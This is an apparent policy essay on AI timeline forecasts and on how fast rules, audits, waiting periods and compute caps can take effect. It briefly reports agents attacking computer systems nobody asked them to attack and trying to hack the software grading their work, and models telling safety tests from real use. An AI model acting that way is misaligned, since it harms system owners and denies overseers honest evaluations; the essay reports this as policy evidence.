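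In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) disputes this limit. He or she argues that the disagreement comes down to whether AI can learn everything people do, and sees no reason why it can't. A company could pay people to let it record their work, including their management of other AI systems, and train the next model on the recordings. This is a serious reply because it offers a way to automate work that nobody can write down as instructions. It is less convincing for decisions that come up rarely or take years to prove right or wrong, since the recordings would contain few examples of success.

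METR's assessment of Anthropic is a more direct challenge to Narayanan's warning that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress. If METR is right, automation has already sped up progress at Anthropic. But AI companies can change their own methods quickly, so the result provides little evidence about how fast a hospital or a court would change.

In his July talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" the pattern breaks, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but expects limits outside the laboratory to prevent sudden mass unemployment. This condition makes the framework harder to test, because supporters can treat any sudden change as the exception. They could fix this by stating in advance how fast productivity or job losses would have to rise before they abandoned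 the framework.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize and formerly a researcher at Epoch AI, has given dates for several milestones:

| When | Milestone | Erdil's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | US economic growth above 5% a year | 2055–2060 |
| April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The dates come from *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The milestones differ, so the table does not show that Erdil's forecast moved 15 to 20 years earlier. But if full automation includes all remote work, his date for remote work must have moved at least five years earlier.

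Erdil sees no current trend that would lead AI to automate everything within two or three years. He has also doubted that better software alone could set off runaway progress, and he expects machines to have difficulty with tasks people find easy, such as handling objects. METR's results weaken his argument about software somewhat, because AI already seems to be speeding up research. But METR did not test what would happen if the chip supply stopped growing.

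By November 2026, Erdil gave around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought even a 20% chance was high enough to require a serious plan, so a median forecast of 2040 does not justify ignoring the next three years.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AI agents would take about a decade to work properly. Longterm Wiki preserves an article by FutureSearch that supports this view. FutureSearch had helped write the forecast behind *AI 2027* and predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors expected.

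An agent has since improved a small training program for Karpathy, but this was the easiest kind of task because a computer could score every attempt. The failures of agents in Epoch AI's research test and of the AI manager at the Stockholm café are closer to the problems he had in mind. His decade ends in 2035, which makes him one of the more optimistic among people who expect later dates.

The philosopher Dan Williams shares some of these doubts, but argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the best sceptical arguments concern how fast and how far AI will change the world, not the direction of that change. That seems a fair reading of Narayanan, Kapoor and Erdil. Their arguments are much stronger for milestones defined by economic effect than for milestones such as the Automated Coder, which one company could reach without anyone else changing how they work.

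### Short-range accuracy and long-range dates

The evidence so far doesn't show that people who predicted the past two years well are more reliable about the next twenty. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also covers a narrow range of opinion, because 90% of the forecasters expected the milestone by 2040.

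In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. Those risks included pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, so the result is only indirect evidence about timelines.

One reason for these results is that people with very different timelines often make the same short-range predictions. Lifland and Erdil disagree more about what benchmark scores mean for automation than about how fast the scores will rise. If two forecasters both expect a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a result of 40% supports neither over the other. A result favours one view only to the extent that its supporters gave that result a higher probability than the other side did.

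Even when Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree on a question, the outcome may not clearly show whose view is more accurate. If AI surpasses every human expert before 2029, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome at least 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given that outcome at least 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did, which is weak evidence if Kokotajlo's figure was only just above 50%. Measuring how much AI speeds up research, or how much work it does without supervision, would distinguish between their views sooner than another benchmark score would.

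Some people do have good records over longer periods. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario for the years up to 2026 that Williams says has held up surprisingly well. This record deserves some weight, but people remember the scenario because it was accurate, and they have probably forgotten many less successful ones.

AI systems may eventually provide better evidence. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to less conventional ones. The next questions from the 2022 tournament settle in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

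## Comparing forecast dates with the time rules take

Forecasts that differ by decades can still help a government judge whether a particular rule will be ready in time. The government can compare each forecast with the rule's lead time, which is the time from the decision to adopt a rule or safeguard until it works in practice. A forecast of 2030 leaves plenty of time for a promise that companies can carry out in three months, but not for a treaty that takes 15 years to negotiate.

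### The chance that a rule comes too late

Once a forecaster has estimated the lead time, L, the timeline gives the rest:

chance that the milestone comes first = F(L)

Here F(L) is the probability that the milestone arrives within L years of the decision. Suppose a forecaster gives a dangerous capability a 10% chance of arriving within one year, 40% within three years and 50% within five. A rule that takes three years has a 40% chance of coming too late. Cutting its lead time to one year would reduce that to 10%.

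Lead times are uncertain too. If the same rule is equally likely to take one year or five, its chance of coming too late is the average of 10% and 50%, or 30%. Using the average lead time of three years would wrongly give 40%. The calculation also assumes the two dates are independent. If legislators hurry when they see AI improving quickly, the true chance is somewhat lower.

### How long recent rules took

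The table shows the time from the first public version of each rule to the date its duties start. For the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by six AI companies, the time is measured from the signing.

| Rule | Proposed | Start or deadline | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord: external auditors | September 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 3 months |
| White House Accord: control standards | September 2026 | 31 January 2027 | 4 months |
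| Illinois law: first duties | May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 8 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
| UN framework for AI risks | November 2026 | November 2027 (target) | 1 year, if met |
| Illinois law: independent audits | May 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 20 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
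| EU AI Act: standalone high-risk systems | April 2021 | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in products | April 2021 | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |
| Autonomous weapons | About 2013 | Draft due in late 2028 | At least 15 years |

The three state laws apply mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe each new model's risks, and report serious incidents. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York 72 hours. Illinois also allows 72 hours and is the only one of the three to require independent audits.

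The lead time depends on which proposal one counts from. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the California bill to 7 January 2025, but MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes it as largely a whistleblower bill at first. The later version was meant to carry out the recommendations of a working group that reported in June 2025, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law took about six months counting from that report, but well over a year counting from SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 before setting up the group.

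The Illinois legislature passed its AI law very quickly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that a senator filed the bill in January 2025, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced its whole text with the AI law in May 2026. Both houses passed it 18 days later. Most of the 20 months before audits begin is preparation time, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says will let developers build their compliance programmes.

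New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version required annual independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the final one does not. California made a similar cut after earlier proposals that included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. If the count starts with those proposals, audits will have taken about three years, not 20 months.

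SB 1047 never took effect, so it is not in the table. Lead times taken only from successful laws are therefore too short, and an estimate for a new proposal should include the chance that it fails and its supporters have to start again.

Deadlines can change even after a law is adopted. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months for standalone systems and 12 months for those built into products. It appeared in the EU's official journal nine days before the first deadline. It also bans AI tools made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and that ban started less than five months after the regulation was adopted. A ban on a clearly defined use needs much less preparation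 than a system of standards and inspections.

The fastest commitments in the table are voluntary. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. Hiring an auditor is much quicker than completing an audit, so the accord's three months and the Illinois law's 20 months are not directly comparable.

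International rules take the longest to make. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports António Guterres's call for a global framework. His one-year deadline looks ambitious given the record on autonomous weapons. Governments talked for 13 years before agreeing in November 2026 to start drafting rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

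### Will the Illinois audits start in time?

Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028, so this is also the chance that it will arrive before the audits begin.

The LEAP panel's experts expect much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a lower quartile of 2039, which implies a 20% chance by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25). The institute did not publish a figure for 2028, when the audits begin, but if the chance rises at a steady rate from the survey in spring 2026, it would be only about 2.5% by then.

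These figures are only roughly comparable. The panel's definition of AGI sets a lower bar for performance, but it requires that the AGI be on sale and that most panellists agree it exists. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, and the panel answered before METR's November report on Anthropic.

A legislator can combine the groups' forecasts without deciding which group is right. If the AI Futures Project's view gets a weight of only one in six, with 50% taken as its midpoint, the combined chance is about 10%. With equal weights, it is 26%.

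The Illinois timetable also looked safer when legislators chose it. As late as August 2026, even Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but by November his whole team thought 2027 likely. The audits' start date did not change, so by this forecast they became much more likely to come too late.

Some of the law's protections come sooner. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no later start date for incident reports, or for the summaries of risks from internal use that companies must normally send the state every three months, so these should begin in January 2027. From 2028, companies must also hire an auditor each year and publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it, so the first audit results may not appear until around the end of 2028. If the monthly chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI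 stays constant, the AI Futures Project's range for the probability that it arrives by January 2029 rises to roughly 55% to 85%.

### Auditors, staff and technical safeguards

A rule cannot work until there are people qualified to carry it out. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and bars them from having a financial interest in the companies they audit. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 2.5 full-time staff 11 weeks. At that rate, auditing six companies at once would take 15 full-time specialists, and a single team would need about 15 months to audit them in turn. These estimates are rough because METR was studying the pace of research, not compliance with a law.

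Even fifteen people may be hard to find, because few have the skills and the companies that signed the accord are looking for auditors now. That hiring could help Illinois, since auditors hired this winter will have a year's experience by 2028. They can also practise on the risk plans that California has required since January 2026. Without those plans they would have little to study, because Illinois does not require published plans until the day the audits begin.

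Governments also need staff. The EU attributed its postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that national enforcement can begin only when member states have created the necessary authorities. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services and will charge large developers for its running costs. The office may therefore not have to compete for state funding, but it still has to recruit specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

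Technical safeguards vary even more in how long they take. The EU's standards were still unfinished almost two years after the AI Act became law. A safeguard that needs a new secure data centre would probably take at least two years, judging by how long ordinary gigawatt sites take to build. Nobody can give a reliable lead time for a safeguard that depends on unsolved research. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher reliably pursue the goals they intend. Planners should allow for the possibility that a method for doing this arrives very late or never.

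Existing safeguards can also stop working. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Developers may have to redesign their tests for each generation of models, and each redesign takes time.

How long rules take depends largely on whether the steps can overlap. If a law takes one year to pass, its standards take two years to write and its auditors take one year to train, the whole process takes four years in sequence. Starting all three steps at once shortens it to two years, although some of the work will be wasted if the law fails or changes.

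### Acceleration shortens the warning

Many governments will act only after AI reaches a level that alarms them. Their time to respond is the gap between that level and the dangerous one, which can shrink even if AI becomes dangerous on the same date.

Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in exactly four years, either through steady progress or through progress that starts more slowly but doubles in speed every year. For each path, the table shows how much warning time remains once AI has covered a given part of the distance to that capability.

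| Distance covered | Warning with steady progress | Warning if speed doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 36 months | 21 months |
| Half | 24 months | 11 months |
| Three quarters | 12 months | 5 months |

A government that waits until the halfway point and then needs 20 months, as Illinois does for its audits, finishes four months early on the steady path and nine months late on the accelerating path. Until the halfway point, the accelerating path also looks less alarming, because AI is less advanced at each date than on the steady path.

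Yearly reports are a poor guide on such a path because more than half of the progress comes in the final year. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* calls for the state's first annual safety report in January 2028, and the first Illinois report is due by January 2029. Both states also require quarterly summaries of internal risks, which should give earlier warning, but these are confidential, so few people outside the responsible agencies will see them.

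### Medians and signing dates

Treating the median date as a deadline is a common error, because a rule that is ready exactly at the median has a 50% chance of being too late. A 15-year treaty process that starts now would end in 2041, nine years before the LEAP experts' median of 2050, but the panel's quartiles imply about a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2041. To keep the risk of being late to 10%, a planner has to use the date by which the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving. A plan probably contains this error if it gives only one date and doesn't cover what happens if the milestone comes sooner.

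A law can take years to apply in full, so counting it as working from the day it is signed is another error. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. *Article 113, EU AI Act* delayed fines for those developers until August 2026, so for two years the EU could not use the law to fine the companies building the most capable models.

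Penalties also affect whether a rule works in practice. In Illinois, the attorney general has to bring a civil case, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. Companies may comply anyway to protect their reputations, but a planner who relies on the fine alone should assume that the law will take effect in practice later than its start date.

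## Choosing measures when the date is uncertain

Governments have to choose measures while forecasters still disagree by decades. Rules adopted on limited evidence may turn out useless or harmful, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government can take measures that help on any timeline, write rules that take effect when AI reaches a measured capability, slow development to gain time, or combine these approaches.

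### Measures that pay on any timeline

Let p be the chance that a dangerous milestone arrives early. A measure is worth its cost if:

p × benefit if early + (1 − p) × benefit if late > cost

Suppose that hiring government evaluators costs 3 units and brings a benefit of 20 if the milestone is early and 5 if it is late. Hiring them is then worthwhile whatever the date. An emergency programme with the same cost, but a benefit of 20 if the milestone is early and none if it is late, is worthwhile only if the chance of an early milestone is above 15%. The AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 would justify the programme, but the roughly 2.5% implied by the LEAP panel's answers would not.

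Evaluation capacity has some value on every timeline because models soon become too capable for existing tests. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend permanent funding for organisations outside the AI companies to keep writing new tests. They also want governments to employ people who can assess AI developments.

Incident reporting is similarly useful whatever the date, since it shows how systems fail in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents in 2026 attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their work. The damage was small, but the incident helped change his mind, and he gave it as one of two reasons for slowing down, along with the speed at which AI was improving.

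Some measures depend on a short timeline, such as hiring auditors at emergency rates, moving computing power from customers to safety research and halting training runs. If the milestone is decades away, most of the money spent on them is wasted. Other measures depend on a long timeline, such as a doctoral programme that produces its first graduates in five years, which would do nothing about a danger that arrives in two years.

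The main weakness of measures that suit everyone is that they may be too small. Sarma and colleagues accept that much of the preparation they recommend may come too late if AGI arrives within one to four years. They therefore want agencies to plan for short timelines too, as defence planners prepare for unlikely wars.

### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress

If a rule takes effect only when AI reaches a given capability, legislators don't have to choose between a forecast of 2027 and one of 2050, and the rule costs companies little if progress stalls. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that a government should revise plans based on a long timeline: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first may be close. In METR's November results, the best models could handle tasks about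 a working week long. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach two weeks around March 2027.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, contains a trigger that was tested in 2026. Cotra sets out its two conditions:

1. The company observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
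2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's capability index has recently grown by about 29 points a year. Twice its old growth rate would be about 30, and the one-point difference is far smaller than the measurement error. METR's estimate is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under standard assumptions about the error, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is roughly 40%.

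The wording is also open to dispute. The first condition requires only an expectation, so a company that expects even slightly more acceleration has already met it. The second condition could mean that AI caused most of the speed-up, or that AI alone doubled the pace. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration satisfies the first reading but not the second, because AI's own contribution would then be a factor of about 1.7.

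Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its stock market filing that same week, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The public version of its August risk report put the speed-up below two, but Brinsa reports that the private version also called it "plausible" that the speed-up exceeded two overall. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

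METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant as an early warning. METR's "plausible" fits the evidence better than a firm yes or no.

The larger problem is that Anthropic makes the official judgement itself, and a company has an obvious reason to decide that it has not triggered its own rule. Outside review helps, and METR expected Anthropic to change the public version of an earlier risk report after METR criticised it. But the public cannot check the judgement because of Anthropic's redactions. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily.

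Much of the dispute was avoidable. A better trigger would specify the index, the baseline years, who decides and how sure that person must be. A rule that required a 25% chance of having passed a factor of two would have taken effect by November, while one that required 95% would not have. A trigger also needs an agreed response to have any effect.

### Why a six-week delay gains two or three days

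Amodei argued in his September essay that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make models reliably pursue their intended goals. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the essay within a day.

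At the end of November, Anthropic announced two steps of its own. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, as Parekh describes. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into more capable ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require such a wait, initially of 60 to 90 days.

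The AI Futures Project put these measures through its model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The waiting periods do more, if companies keep to them throughout and apply them to every improvement:

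| Waiting period | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay achieves so little because research continues. Anthropic's staff and AI agents can go on running experiments and improving algorithms, and the postponed model will benefit from whatever they find. A rough check gives a similar answer. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs took about a tenth of R&D compute. If a company lost that tenth for 42 days, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, it would lose:

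42 × (1 − √0.9) ≈ 2.2 days

The close match is partly luck. In reality, the company can use those chips for experiments but has to wait longer for help from a better model.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every model that does the research. Each delayed model delays its successor, which then has to wait as well. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It uses the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so its results do not independently confirm his.

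Critics have called the 14-day wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the six waits would gain only 84 days. Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment, and Lifland sees some value in practising the technique.

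### What a longer delay would require

To gain a year, companies would have to restrict research itself. Gan's model of a leading AI company gives an idea of how severely. In it, the company takes 18 months at full speed to get from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Its compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute devoted to research. If the company keeps only a fraction c of the research compute it would otherwise have used, the journey takes:

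months = 12 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1.83 ÷ √c)

| Limit on research compute | Months to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Cut by half | 22 | 4 |
| Cut by 85% | 30 | 12 |
| Cut by 97% | 42 | 24 |
| Frozen at its starting amount | 32 | 14 |
| Frozen at half its starting amount | 45 | 27 |

Halving research compute gains only four months, partly because the company's total compute keeps doubling. Freezing research compute without cutting it first gains more than a year. The last two rows use the same model but hold research speed per unit of capability steady instead of letting it grow with compute. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about growth and on no rival overtaking the company, but they suggest that capping research compute would achieve much more than delaying one training run.

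Lifland favours such caps. He objects to rules that block a model until its developer shows it is safe, because nobody can yet assess the risks well enough to avoid contested judgements. He also thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the US negotiates an international agreement. The project's AI 2040 plan describes such an agreement. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

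Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, doesn't want to give up its benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. The objection is fair, because the case for delaying a few months rather than several years depends on how soon researchers can solve alignment.

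Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Companies could do so by limiting capability itself and raising the limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They would need a way to measure capability. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

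Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it misses much of what makes models capable. Limiting perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text. The gains from reasoning models since 2024 make this a serious objection. A capability limit would need a broader measure and would lead to the same disputes as Anthropic's threshold.

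Forecasters doubt that any of these plans will gain much time. A panel from the forecasting organisation Swift Centre gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing will delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI by a year or more. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar calculates that the panel's answers make the AI Futures Project's median dates seven to nine months later, assuming that a slowdown is equally likely on every timeline.

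### Dividing compute between safety and capability

Slowing research can increase the danger if nobody uses the extra time to improve safety. Gan's model includes a risk from each gain in capability and a further risk for every month that people use models at a dangerous level of capability. Slower research adds months of exposure, so it helps only if safety knowledge grows fast enough to compensate.

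At full speed, the modelled company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Gan asks how best to increase the safety share if customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during those 18 months. The best approach is to move compute from customers to safety early, because knowledge gained early gives protection from then on. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Taking compute from capability research as well improves these results by less than one percentage point.

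These percentages come from assumed risks, so they are more useful for comparing policies than as absolute figures. The comparison also depends on how the company uses its compute, because capability research becomes the better source of compute if research uses more than 64% of the total. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes from those figures that the compute should come from research. But not all of that 73% is research. If more than about nine percentage points go to other uses, research may fall below the 64% threshold and the conclusion may not hold.

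The expected date matters more for deciding when to begin than for deciding who should bear the burden. In Gan's model, the length of the dangerous period has little effect on which source requires less sacrifice. Customers lose about two months' worth of services to the extra safety work over the 18 months. If a company started five years early and kept up the same sacrifice, however, customers would lose about seven months' worth more, and its researchers would be studying models quite unlike the dangerous ones.

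A company that expects Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 2028 should therefore move compute to safety now. One that expects it in the 2040s can give safety a smaller, steady share and raise it when a capability trigger is met. Gan finds that committing to fixed shares before knowing how well safety research works makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless the safety work also speeds up capability.

### Objections to acting early

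Rules written too early often fit badly. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer will be able to match today's 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model next year with a third of the compute, and the new model will fall outside the laws. Legislators can reduce the problem by letting an agency adjust the details. Amodei's proposal, for example, would let an agency lengthen the waiting period substantially.

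False alarms also reduce trust. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 50% chance, half of them don't happen, and the public may not remember the percentage. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* notes that earlier calls for a pause seem premature in hindsight, given what AI could do then. Officials can limit the damage by stating probabilities and choosing measures they can reverse. Waiting for certainty is also risky. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that, in a September paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to act before it is too late.

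Forecasts can benefit the people who publish them. Critics have accused Anthropic of marketing through fear, and its shares rose about 8% on the day it announced its waiting period. Jensen Huang, who opposed the call to slow down, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that a slowdown would affect. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause that its own forecasts support. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

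A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has a stake in it. In August, Anthropic's public statement made its acceleration sound smaller than its private report did, which is hard to explain as hype. Readers can discount unsupported claims and give more weight to published track records and outside measurements.

The most difficult objection is that rivals may not slow down. President Trump has opposed slowing AI because it could give China an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. His administration is willing to restrict individual products, and in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks. But restricting sales does not stop a company from using its models for research. China has called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI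 giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to analyse whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. A simple example with invented numbers shows why the rival matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a company goes ahead, 10% if it and its rival both wait, and 35% if it waits while a more careless rival goes ahead. If q is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is safer when:

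10q + 35(1 − q) < 30

This holds when q is above 20%. A company that also cares about losing customers needs a higher q, and one that cannot tell whether its rival has stopped may never be confident enough.

Verification is central to any slowdown. Anthropic says it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

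Many people would support a slowdown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of AI researchers surveyed in November favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Among American adults, 64% think AI is developing too fast. About eight in ten think it is very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half say the same about competing with China. These results do not show that people would accept a slowdown by their own country alone.

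Tools for verifying a slowdown are worth developing even if a government doubts the early forecasts. Developing them doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, and negotiators could not invent them quickly in a crisis. The US and China have already agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a much smaller step but gives them a channel for discussing further steps.
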